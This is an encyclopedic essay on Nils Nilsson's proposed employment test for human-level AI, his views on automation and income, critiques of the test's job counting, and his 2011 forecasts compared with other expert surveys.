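# Nils Nilsson's employment test and forecasts for human-level AI, 2005–2011

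## Nilsson's case for returning to human-level AI

Nils Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American computer scientist and an early leader in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2005 he argued that the field should return to its founders' aim of building machines with the general abilities of people. He also proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do. In 2011 he estimated when AI might be able to do most of those jobs. Both proposals rest on views about machines and paid work that he had held since the early 1980s.

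Nilsson earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958 and joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1961, where he worked for 23 years. Between 1966 and 1972 he co-directed the building of Shakey, a robot that used a camera and a range-finder to navigate a room full of large objects, according to Stanford News in *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86* (2019). He helped write two of the algorithms behind Shakey, A\* and STRIPS. A\* finds the shortest route to a goal by adding the distance traveled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. STRIPS plans a sequence of actions from a description of what each action requires and changes. Nilsson chaired Stanford's computer science department from 1985 to 1990. He died in April 2019, before today's language models were developed.

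### What Nilsson meant by human-level AI

In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) described human-level AI as artifacts that can do most things humans can do, specifically those that people think require intelligence. He noted that other researchers used "artificial general intelligence" in roughly the same sense. The definition concerns only performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or working like a brain.

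In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to the phrase "human-level" because it suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. He points out that a 1970s pocket calculator beats everyone at multiplication and that a chimpanzee beats people at some short-term memory tasks. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it applies less to Nilsson's definition, which refers to the range of things people do and doesn't need a single scale.

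Nilsson also called human-level AI "strong AI", meaning AI that would do people's work for them, and contrasted it with "weak AI", which would help people do their work. The philosopher John Searle, who coined both terms in 1980, had instead used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and "weak AI" for the claim that it is a powerful tool for studying one.

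The best-known test for machine intelligence at the time was Alan Turing's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can a machine think?" with the question whether a machine can be linguistically indistinguishable from a human. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Nilsson cited two critics of the test within the field, Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, who argued on practical and methodological grounds against using it to measure AI's progress. His alternative was based on work, a subject he had first taken up more than twenty years earlier.

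### Machines, jobs and income in the 1980s

Nilsson was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1982–83, and in his presidential address he set the field mainly technical goals. *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001* (1983) presents a view of AI built on declarative knowledge, in which a program stores what it knows as explicit statements and reasons from them. Nilsson added "semantic attachments", which link the symbols in those statements to procedures and data structures made for the problem at hand. With such a link, a program can check that seven exceeds five by running a comparison instead of proving it from the axioms of arithmetic.

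In the address, Nilsson also proposed developing a "computer individual", a system with a continuing existence in time, because he thought the project would stimulate research. Most programs of the period started afresh with every problem. A system that persists can accumulate what it learns, and his later idea of a machine that people educate depends on this ability.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He reasoned that people ought to greet this prospect enthusiastically, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He found it paradoxical that many feared it instead, and he offered an economic and a psychological explanation. In a later reply to readers, he named the two problems he had in mind, which were how to distribute income and how people could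 make rewarding use of their time. Unemployment itself did not trouble him, because he thought people would welcome it if society could solve those two problems.

Jim Kornell, Robert Park, Christopher Dungan, Joop Schopman and David Drager responded in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (1985). Park disputed the technical premise, quoting Nilsson's report that many AI scientists expected machines to overtake the human mind within fifty years at the latest, and perhaps within twenty (between 2004 and 2034). He answered that a machine would probably never learn a language as small children do, by listening and watching, and he doubted that machines would ever do original AI research. Nilsson replied that he would not care to bet on such limits lasting.

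The other objections were social. Kornell wanted poor countries to control the sources of their own prosperity, and Nilsson agreed with everything Kornell had written. Dungan warned that higher output would exhaust minerals and pollute air and water, and that poor countries would gain nothing unless someone sent them capital and know-how. He also expected the people who still had to work to be resentful. Nilsson accepted that resource depletion and pollution were as serious as the problems he had raised, but said he had not set out to write about the world's most pressing needs.

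Drager pointed out that after fifty years of great progress in automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. He expected employment and unemployment both to continue, with displaced workers suffering the consequences. His forecast is based on machines that each took over some tasks and left others to people, so we can infer little from it about a machine that could take over nearly all of them. But he also asked the harder question of how often a factory's workers had voted on whether to automate.

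Nilsson's answer is the clearest statement of his position on income. He wrote that asking workers to choose between keeping a dull job with its pay and losing both rigs the outcome. They should also have the option of automating the work and using the higher productivity to pay for "an income decoupled from toil". In his view, technologists could supply only half of this arrangement, and everyone would have to work together on the other, socioeconomic half.

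Schopman, a Dutch academic at Utrecht, had already argued that paying people who do not work might fail. The government would need revenue, and the owners of fully automated factories would leave for countries with lower taxes. He concluded that no country could manage the change alone. Nilsson replied only that Schopman seemed to have no solutions of his own, which may have been true but did not address who could tax the owners.

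### From the drift into tools to the argument of 2005

Nilsson criticized his own field in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He wrote that AI had at first aimed at programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Early statements support this. John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer study, the meeting regarded as the start of the field, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A year later Herbert Simon predicted that in the "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The emphasis later moved to what Nilsson called performance programs, which are highly competent within one narrow area of expertise.

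Nilsson wanted to keep the specialised programs. He proposed "habile" systems, general programs that would learn to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. In 1995 he claimed that a shift back toward general competence was just beginning.

*Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk Nilsson gave about fifty years after the field began, tells the same history as a mountaineering story. Researchers camp below the peak of human-level AI and find the early stretches easy. When the climb gets harder, some decide it is nobler to use their gear to help people along the routes. Others develop methods so powerful that they wander off into "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. On this account, the field gave up its goal partly because it was succeeding at other things. Nilsson added that reaching the summit might take another fifty years or longer, which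 moved the outer date from 2034, the one he had reported in 1984, to somewhere past the middle of the century.

Nilsson's 2005 *AI Magazine* article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, turned the complaint into an argument about work. In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he starts from the premise that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans can do, including the jobs at which people earn a living. Human-level AI would therefore make it possible to automate, in words that Brynjolfsson quotes, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". Anyone who takes the founders' goal seriously has to accept this consequence, which Nilsson had welcomed since 1984.

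Engineers might automate most jobs with thousands of separate programs, such as one for payroll and another for sorting parcels, and still have no machine that could take on a job nobody had prepared it for. Nilsson argued against this approach and in favor of general-purpose, educable systems. Such a system would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach it any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Each new job would require instruction rather than a new program.

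Turing had made a similar argument about hardware, and Nilsson quoted it to students in his 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Because a universal computer can be programmed to do different jobs, engineers don't need to build a new machine for each one. Similarly, teaching an educable system would replace much of the programming.

### The six approaches in the 2008 lecture

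The argument for an educable system leaves open how to build one, and on this Nilsson was cautious. He told the students that the whole enterprise rests on the physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which holds that a computer has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action, and he reminded them that it is "just a hypothesis". He then sorted what AI had tried into six approaches:

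- programming activities that seem to require intelligence, such as playing games, recognising speech or giving an expert's judgement
- programming the processes that seem to underlie intelligence, such as logical reasoning, search, planning and learning
- imitating the brain, with neural networks or models of the neocortex
- simulating simple organisms and working up to more complex ones, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did with his crawling robots
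- simulating biological evolution, with genetic algorithms
- educating simple, child-like programs so that they become more capable

The last of these is the approach he had recommended in 2005, and he gave three examples. In 1950 Turing proposed a "child programme" that would simulate a child's mind and then be taught, because this should be easier than simulating an adult's. Nicholas Cassimatis's "cognitive substrate" is a small set of basic mechanisms for reasoning about things like time, space and cause, from which Cassimatis hoped to derive the rest of human thought. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was much more laborious. Its staff wrote millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand as logical sentences, hoping that the program would eventually know enough to go on learning for itself.

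The three differ over how much a program must have before teaching works. Turing expected to build in little, while Lenat thought that a learner without a vast stock of common sense would not understand its lessons. This matters to Nilsson's argument because, if the starting stock has to be as large as Lenat believed, building the one educable system could take as much labour as building the thousands of special programs it is meant to replace. Nilsson did not claim to know. He asked on a slide which of the six approaches would succeed, and answered that we would have to wait and see.

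Nilsson listed 22 technical tools that the six approaches had produced, from Bayesian networks to reinforcement learning, and noted that researchers were applying them in genomics, medicine, aeronautics, business and other fields. But he said "little work is being done" toward human-level AI, and he asked the students why. One answer, from his mountaineering story, is that the tools were too useful elsewhere. His remark also counts against the revival he had announced in 1995, because thirteen years later he could not point to much of it.

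Nilsson ended the lecture with a chart he credited to Peter Hart, a co-inventor of A\*. It plots AI's achievements against the age of a person with the same skill. Around 1970, AI was on its way to matching a 40-year-old medical diagnostician, and by 2005 it could match a 20-year-old hot-rod driver. The chart has only question marks for the abilities of a ten-year-old. AI had been acquiring human skills in roughly the reverse of the human order, and it still lacked the general competence of a child, which was the starting point for education in Turing's scheme.

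### Brynjolfsson's objection

Nilsson assumed that machines able to do most human work would be good, provided society shared the proceeds. Brynjolfsson disputes this. He distinguishes automation, in which machines replace human labour, from augmentation, in which they let people do things they could not do before. He uses these terms instead of "strong" and "weak" AI. He grants that both automation and augmentation raise productivity, but argues that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers all have too strong an incentive to automate. One of his examples is US tax law, under which the top federal rate in 2021 was 37% on income from labour and 20% on long-term capital gains.

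As part of his case, he imagines that Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but still only clay pots, horse-drawn carts and the medicine of their day. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

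This part of the case is weak against Nilsson. Daedalus's machines can do only the jobs the Greeks already had, but an educable system could learn new jobs as they came up. If it matched people in every area, it could also help invent the new goods.

The other part of Brynjolfsson's argument is about power, and here the same ability of an educable system to learn new jobs counts against Nilsson. Brynjolfsson argues that workers can bargain because production needs something they own, above all the knowledge in their heads, which nobody can take from them. When that knowledge moves into machines, the machines' owners gain the bargaining power too. He accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle spread its income widely, as Nilsson favoured in 1985. But the people living on that income would struggle to defend it, since they would depend on whoever controlled the technology. He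 calls this equilibrium the Turing Trap. In the past, displaced workers regained bargaining power through new occupations, but they could no longer do so if machines could learn those occupations too.

Nilsson and Brynjolfsson agree that the distribution of income is the central problem, but they differ over whether people can still solve it once machines do the work. Nilsson treated it as a choice that society could make separately from the technology. When Drager pressed him on the power of owners, he replied that we must surely be allowed to hope. Brynjolfsson gives a reason to think that the technology changes who gets to choose, and Schopman's worry about owners leaving for tax havens supports the same conclusion. Nilsson's writings of the 1980s contain no real answer to either of them. This weakens his case for welcoming human-level AI, but not his claim that such machines are possible.

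Brynjolfsson separately doubts that claim because he thinks automating a whole job is often brutally difficult. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, he notes, but a radiologist's job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In work published in 2018, he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined how suitable 950 occupations were for the machine learning of the time. They found many occupations in which machines could do some of the tasks, but none in which machines could do them all.

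## The employment test and how to count jobs

Nilsson proposed the employment test in his 2005 article as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted by the Foresight Institute. He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", so the score could rise for decades before any system passed.

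To illustrate the test, Nilsson printed 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a US listing of occupations. He showed students the same 22 in his 2008 lecture and said the full list had more than 1,500. He expected some colleagues, even ones who wanted human-level AI, to object that the test was "far too difficult" because nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He responded by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

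Later in the article he added that testers could check only whether employers had the capability to automate a job, not whether they had done so. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this passage in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). Nilsson added it partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. So a job counts as soon as a machine could do it, even if the law or customers' preferences keep a person in it.

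The clause also means that employment statistics cannot determine the score. Someone has to test the machines on the work, and Nilsson left much of the procedure open, including what counts as one job, who judges whether the work is acceptable, and whether the machine may cost more than a person. He hoped for a single system that could do every job but did not require one. These choices can change the score by tens of percentage points.

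### A count of the 22 jobs

The table sorts Nilsson's 22 jobs by the kind of work that takes up most of each.

| Kind of work | Jobs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at a screen | computer programmer; financial examiner; geographer; meeting and convention planner; paralegal; procurement and sales engineer; proofreader | 7 |
| Face to face, or mixed | library assistant; lodging manager; marriage and family counselor; receptionist; retail salesperson; tour guide and escort | 6 |
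| Mostly physical | dishwasher; engine and other machine assembler; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; hand packer and packager; home health aide; maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; security guard; small engine repairer | 9 |

Software that could do all seven screen jobs would score 7 out of 22, or 32%. If it could also do the six face-to-face and mixed jobs, it would score 13 out of 22, or 59%. Nilsson's 2011 forecasts are for when AI can do about 80% of jobs, which means 18 on this list. Even with those 13 jobs, a system would need five of the nine physical jobs to reach 18, and that would require capable robots.

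Sorting the jobs requires judgement. A security guard who mostly watches camera feeds could move to the mixed group, which would raise the 59% to 64%. But library assistants shelve books, shop staff restock and tour guides walk around with their groups, and moving those three jobs to the physical group would lower the figure to 45%. No plausible sorting reaches 18 jobs, because that would mean counting jobs like dishwashing and roofing as desk work. Nilsson chose the titles as illustrations, not as a random sample, so 59% is not an estimate for the whole economy.

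One might object that a test of intelligence shouldn't depend on having a suitable body. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, prefers the standard of "human-capable" AI, which is at least as intelligent as people in each significant dimension of human intelligence. A system could meet that standard and still fail as a roofer's helper because no suitable robot body existed, and Nilsson's score would count this as a failure of AI. A tester could check whether the robot or the software was at fault by having a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can do the roofing through the robot, the software is at fault.

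Goertzel also expects that any system that matches people in every area will far exceed them in some. Those strengths would not raise its score on the employment test, since a system that proofreads brilliantly adds one job to the count, the same as one that proofreads acceptably.

### Titles, workers and tasks

Counting titles gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts US employment in May 2025 at about 155.5 million, spread over roughly 830 occupations. One of these is farm labor contractor, with 310 employees. Another is home health and personal care aide, with 4.3 million. Six of the bureau's occupations that correspond to jobs on Nilsson's list show how much the weighting matters:

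| Occupation | Kind of work | US employees, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | Physical | 4.3 million |
| Retail salespersons | Face to face | 3.9 million |
| Meeting, convention and event planners | Screen | 142,860 |
| Computer programmers | Screen | 92,230 |
| Financial examiners | Screen | 67,830 |
| Lodging managers | Mixed | 42,620 |

Software that could do the three screen jobs would cover half of these titles but less than 4% of the workers. If it could do every job except the aides', it would cover five of the six titles, or 83%, but only about half of the workers, so it would exceed 80% only when counting by title.

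One weakness of the weighted count is that it depends on how statisticians divide occupations. The bureau lists 1.69 million software developers separately from its 92,230 computer programmers, although in ordinary speech "computer programmer" covers both. Adding the developers raises the screen jobs' share of these workers from under 4% to about 19%. The bureau also leaves out most of agriculture, the self-employed and people who work for private households. Nilsson's list includes maids and farm workers, so a count from these figures would give too little weight to some of the physical jobs.

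Even so, counting workers suits Nilsson's purpose better than counting job titles. He wanted to know how much paid work machines could take over, and a job title held by 310 people accounts for little of that work. Measured in workers, the 80% threshold is about 124 million American jobs.

A third possibility is to count tasks. Nilsson wrote of the tasks or "jobs" at which people work, as if the words were interchangeable, but counting tasks gives a very different score from counting jobs. The 950 occupations that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied score zero when counted as whole jobs, but would score higher when counted by task. MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work* reports their conclusion that the debate should move away from the full automation of entire jobs.

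The finding predates today's language models, so it no longer measures what AI can do, but the arithmetic behind it still holds. Brynjolfsson's radiologist has 27 tasks, including reading mammograms. A machine that could do 26 of them could do 96% of the tasks but not the whole job. Suppose that every job had 27 tasks, and that a machine could do 95% of all tasks, with its failures scattered at random. It could do every task in about 25% of jobs, which is 0.95 to the 27th power. To reach 80% of jobs, it would need to do 99.2% of tasks.

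Real failures cluster in particular jobs. A program that cannot handle objects fails at nearly all of a dishwasher's tasks but hardly any of a proofreader's, so more jobs would pass than this calculation implies. The two counts would still differ, and counting only whole jobs can hide a large effect on employment. If machines did 26 of a radiologist's 27 tasks, a hospital might keep a few radiologists for the last task and dismiss the others, but the score in whole jobs would still be zero.

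### Who judges, and at what cost

Muehlhauser proposed a way to define "acceptably" precisely. Testers would settle on a list of economically important jobs, write a vocational exam for each, and give the exams to machines. His example was the US commercial driver's license, which requires both a written test and a driving test. He considered four possible definitions of artificial general intelligence, ordered from what seemed to him the easiest to the hardest to meet: passing a Turing test, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree, and passing the employment test. He leaned toward the employment test.

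The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried something similar on a small scale. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two pilot studies in which experts judged how AI would do on 13 tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. The experts expected it to do well on basic reasoning and language, and poorly on nuanced or physically intricate work. They also complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous and that AI and human skills were hard to compare. The studies collected expert opinions, so they fall short of Muehlhauser's proposal to examine the machines themselves.

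More fundamentally, an exam samples only part of a job. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that people who design tests for humans assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who watches a person drive for an hour can assume that the same person will recognise a fallen tree the next day. A machine could pass the same exam and then fail at something no examiner would think to check. A trial period in the actual job would be slower and more expensive than an exam, but would provide much better evidence.

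The result of a trial depends on the standard someone sets for the work. In an MIT study covered in *Fortune* (2026), researchers scored AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits, and models of late 2025 reached it on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of scoring a 9, which meant "superior", never exceeded 50%, however long the task. Nilsson required only acceptable work, and most people in most jobs presumably don't produce superior work every time either. *Fortune*'s conclusion that AI replacements are more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that need several steps, creativity or precision therefore doesn't follow for his test.

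Nilsson's test does not consider cost. A 2017 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and her collaborators defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A robot that cleaned hotel rooms well but cost ten times a maid's wage would pass Nilsson's test and fail theirs. Leaving out cost is consistent with Nilsson's focus on capability, but it means that machines could score high on his test without many people losing their jobs.

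The Foresight Institute gives another reason to distinguish the score from its consequences. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided their relative strengths differ. People might therefore still find work in an economy where machines could do every job. But the principle does not guarantee a wage people could live on. The institute's article also quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the prospect of machines doing almost all jobs for less than human subsistence wages.

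### One system or many

Nilsson wanted educable systems that could learn any job, but his scoring rule refers only to "machines". A thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could score the same as a single system that had learned all thousand jobs. Muehlhauser calls such a collection a "Kludge AI" and argues that it would lack general intelligence.

Nilsson's reply to his colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because humans do all of those jobs only as a group. Muehlhauser calls the test a bit "unfair" because he doubts that any one person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. But he adds that many unusually skilled people could perhaps pass nearly any of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a general AI could presumably train much faster. This is a reasonable defence of requiring one system to learn every job, but in making it he also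 concedes that the requirement goes beyond what any person has ever done.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) address the same problem in their roadmap for artificial general intelligence, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They warn that developers can meet any long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a simple program that hands each task to the right specialist program. They prefer broad families of tasks in settings the developers cannot know in advance. In one of their proposed contests, a system would have to learn video games its makers had never seen.

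The employment test could work the same way. An examiner could wait until a system was finished, draw 22 new job titles at random from the 1,500, and give the system the instruction a new employee would get. A collection of specialist programs would do badly on any job its makers had not prepared for. The result would measure how educable the system was, which is what Nilsson cared about in 2005. The original scoring rule measures how much human work machines could take over by any means, which is more useful to someone worried about employment.

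### Measuring progress before machines can do whole jobs

Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also looked for a replacement for the Turing test in the same 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*. He considered Turing's test a goal rather than a test, because no program could pass it and a failure gave researchers no hint about what to fix. A good challenge, in his view, is only slightly out of reach and gets harder each year. He discussed four:

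- robot soccer, whose organisers make the rules a little harder every year and aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years
- "Handy Andy", a program that must write a five-page report on any subject
- never-ending language learning, in which a program reads in order to get better at reading
- a virtual third-grader, which must master what schools expect of a child of about eight, such as long division or explaining why plants need light

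Cohen faulted the Turing test for giving no partial credit. Nilsson's fraction does give partial credit, but only in whole jobs. Cohen preferred a program that did everything poorly to one that did a single thing brilliantly, and he would have accepted bad reports as long as the program could write them on any subject. Under Nilsson's rule, a perfect proofreading program scores 1 out of 22, while a clumsy, child-like system that attempts all 22 jobs and does none of them acceptably scores zero. Yet the clumsy system is much closer to the educable machine that Nilsson wanted people to build, so Cohen's approach is the better guide for the early stages of Nilsson's project.

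Adams and his eleven co-authors thought that human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure, so they adopted Nilsson's aim of a system that can learn any human job as their "pragmatic" goal. They labelled the end point on their map of the field "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)". They also included the coffee test, based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and called it a special case of the employment test. A robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and the supplies, and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but may not receive physical help. Most ten-year-olds can do this with a little practice, while a housekeeper must also do many other tasks.

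To measure progress along the way, they listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and suggested counting the areas, rather than the jobs, in which a system did well across several settings. Success in half of the areas would be very substantial progress, and success in 90% would mean that researchers were close to the goal. They admitted that this measure is not rigorous, but it can help show why a system fails. A robot that fails as a dishwasher gets a zero on Nilsson's test whether its vision or its grip is at fault, and a score by area of competence would show which.

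### Unpaid and hidden work

Nilsson counted only work that people do for pay. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this ignores the unpaid and badly paid work that AI depends on. Workers around the world label data and moderate posts for small sums. Web users who pick out objects in a picture to prove they are human also produce, without pay, data that companies use to train image recognition. Casilli expects AI to keep needing such work because social norms change and models learn from old data.

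He is right that Nilsson left out unpaid work, but the omission does little to weaken the test as a measure of ability. A machine that passed the test for the jobs of maid, dishwasher and home health aide would have most of the skills that unpaid housework and care require.

Hidden paid workers are a more serious problem. If a company sells an automated receptionist and remote staff quietly take the difficult calls, the machine has not done the job. A tester would have to look for human help during the work and mark the machine down for it. Labour that went into training the machine should not count against it, since people also learn their jobs from others, and we don't say a paralegal's teachers are doing the paralegal's work.

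Casilli's other argument is about the routine, unseen work in every occupation, which the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman called "inconspicuous production" in 1970. For a lawyer, this includes putting the evidence in a file before appearing in front of a judge. Casilli argues that researchers who divide jobs into tasks tend to list only the visible ones, such as the court appearance, and so overestimate how easily machines can replace whole occupations. The studies he criticizes include a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated that language models would affect 80% of the US workforce to at least some extent. That figure is unrelated to Nilsson's 80% threshold, because a model can affect a worker without being able to do that worker's job.

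This last criticism favors Nilsson's choice of whole jobs over tasks. Someone listing a job's tasks can miss a chore that nobody ever wrote down. But if a machine has to do the whole job for several months, its employer will notice when the chore doesn't get done.

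## The forecasts of 2011

In 2011 Nilsson forecast when AI might pass his test, in reply to a questionnaire emailed by Alexander Kruel. Kruel posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to know how academics saw those risks, and he published their answers between 2011 and 2013, according to Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Kruel's standard email described the exchange as "an informal interview for a community blog."

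### The question Nilsson rewrote

Kruel asked Nilsson for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. A note to the question set stricter conditions: no wars, no disasters, and favorable political and economic development.

Nilsson replied that human intelligence has too many facets for a single date. He thought AI was probably already better than many human translators, and that it was better than people at symbolic calculus, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and many kinds of planning and scheduling. So he returned to his employment test and asked when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, without explaining how he had chosen the years.

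Kruel published three other researchers' answers alongside Nilsson's, and none gave a date. David Plaisted remarked that human-level AI always seems to come later than people expect. Hector Levesque said he had no idea, and Peter Bentley thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" was largely meaningless. Nilsson had a question he could answer because he asked about jobs.

The 80% threshold is easier to reach than the 2005 test in one respect, because it leaves out the fifth of jobs that are hardest for machines. But it requires a machine to match the people who hold a job, while the 2005 test only required it to do the job acceptably. Nilsson didn't say whether he meant average workers or the best ones.

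A LessWrong reader pointed out another gap. If testers weight each job by the number of people doing it, the weights will shift as employers hand work to machines. If machines took over all retail sales, for example, the job of salesperson would drop out of the count, and the machines' score could fall because of their success. Testers can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and the weights at one date, such as 2011.

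### No earlier date in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*

In the last chapter of his history of the field, published the year before, Nilsson predicts that people will someday build machines that equal and exceed human intelligence in all its forms. He reasons that humans are themselves machines, and that there will be economic and scientific motives for building others that can do the same things. He gives no specific date, writing only that it would "probably be sometime in this century." The dated forecasts in the chapter are other people's, such as Vernor Vinge's prediction of superintelligence by 2030 and Ray Kurzweil's of a runaway "singularity" in 2045.

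An earlier set of forecasts gave Nilsson reason to be cautious. In 1973 engineers at SRI, led by Oscar Firschein, asked several AI experts when certain products would exist. They used the Delphi method, in which the organizers show participants the group's answers and let them revise their own until the results settle. The median dates for a working prototype were 1976 for an automatic medical diagnostician, 1985 for a voice-operated typewriter, 1987 for a high-quality translator, 1992 for a robot chauffeur and 2000 for a robot servant that could do all the housework. Looking back, Nilsson thought that the chauffeur and the servant were still far off and that the forecasts for the other three had been perhaps only somewhat too optimistic.

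The experts' forecasts were least accurate for the two robots. This matters for Nilsson's own forecast because reaching the 80% threshold also requires robots. Software that did every desk and face-to-face job on his list of 22 would reach only 59%.

Nilsson's 2011 forecasts fit what he had written before, though the 10% chance by 2030 was new. A 90% chance by 2100 is a reasonable translation of "probably" this century, and a 50% chance by 2050 is close to the "another fifty years or longer" of his mountaineering talk.

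### What the dates imply at the end of 2026

Estimating the chance for an earlier year from Nilsson's 10% by 2030 requires an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest is that, from the end of 2011, AI has the same chance *p* of reaching the threshold each year if it hasn't done so already. There are 19 years to the end of 2030, so (1 − *p*)^19 = 0.9, and *p* is about 0.55%. The chance that AI reaches the threshold in the 15 years to the end of 2026 is then 1 − 0.9^(15/19), or about 8%. If it has not done so by then, the chance that it will in 2027–2030 is 1 − 0.9^(4/19), or about 2%.

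But Nilsson's later dates don't fit a constant chance. To get from 10% in 2030 to 50% in 2050, the yearly chance has to average 2.9%, and to get from there to 90% in 2100 it has to average 3.2%. It would be strange for the chance to stay at 0.55% until New Year's Eve 2030 and then jump fivefold. A chance that rises gradually moves some of the 10% from the early years to the late ones:

| Assumed yearly chance | Threshold met by end of 2026 | Met in 2027–2030, if not before |
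|---|---|---|
| Constant from the end of 2011 to 2030 | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Rising from zero in proportion to the time since 2011 | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Rising faster, to match both the 2030 and the 2050 dates | 5.5% | 4.7% |

Neither rising curve fits all three of Nilsson's dates. The slower one gives 90% by 2100, as he did, but only 36% by 2050. The faster one gives more than 99% by 2100. Three dates are too few to choose between the curves, and it seems unlikely that Nilsson had a particular one in mind.

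All the figures in the last column are well below 10%, because part of Nilsson's 10% covered years that have now passed. They are also based only on what he believed in 2011. Someone making a forecast today would start from what AI can do now, and could get a very different number.

Kruel's condition about catastrophes makes a smaller difference. A reader who saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe halting progress before 2050 would lower Nilsson's 50% for that year to between 45% and 50%, depending on how likely AI was to reach the threshold first. The main condition still holds, because no catastrophe has halted AI research. Taken literally, the note's "no wars" condition failed long ago.

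### The other interviewees

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, reports in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) that Kruel interviewed 37 experts. For the 20 who gave full numerical answers, it computed median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Nilsson's dates are 5, 15 and 30 years later than these medians.

Nilsson's forecast does not show that he was more pessimistic than his colleagues, because many of them answered a different question. LessWrong readers had urged Kruel to define "human-level". One suggested AI about as good as people at activities such as programming, engineering and research, while another liked Nilsson's threshold of 80% of jobs. Kruel's later questionnaire was close to the first suggestion. It asked about AI that could match or beat people at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, even if it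 was stronger in some of these fields than in others.

A system could meet that definition without being able to wash dishes, and most of the jobs on Nilsson's list have little to do with any of the four subjects. Kruel's later question is harder in another respect, because first-rate mathematics is beyond most people and few jobs require it. Someone who expected robots to lag behind software would give an earlier date for Kruel's question than for Nilsson's, while someone who expected machines to learn research last would give a later one.

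The medians also depend on who answered. Seventeen of the 37 did not give a full set of dates, and people who share Plaisted's suspicion that human-level AI is always later than expected may be more likely to decline to give them. AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 interviewees with usable predictions as researchers in artificial general intelligence, who had chosen to work on that goal and presumably thought it reachable. In a list of similar surveys, AI Impacts warns that several of the groups probably contain too many optimists.

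Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked the question closest to Nilsson's in their 2012–13 survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. (Bostrom also quoted Nilsson from the Kruel interviews in his book *Superintelligence*, as the online *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes.) The table shows the survey's answers next to those from two conference surveys on the AI Impacts list.

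| Respondents | Question | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2011 | About 80% of jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 20 full answers | Human-level AI; later, science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI conference, 2009, 21 people | Human-level AI | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
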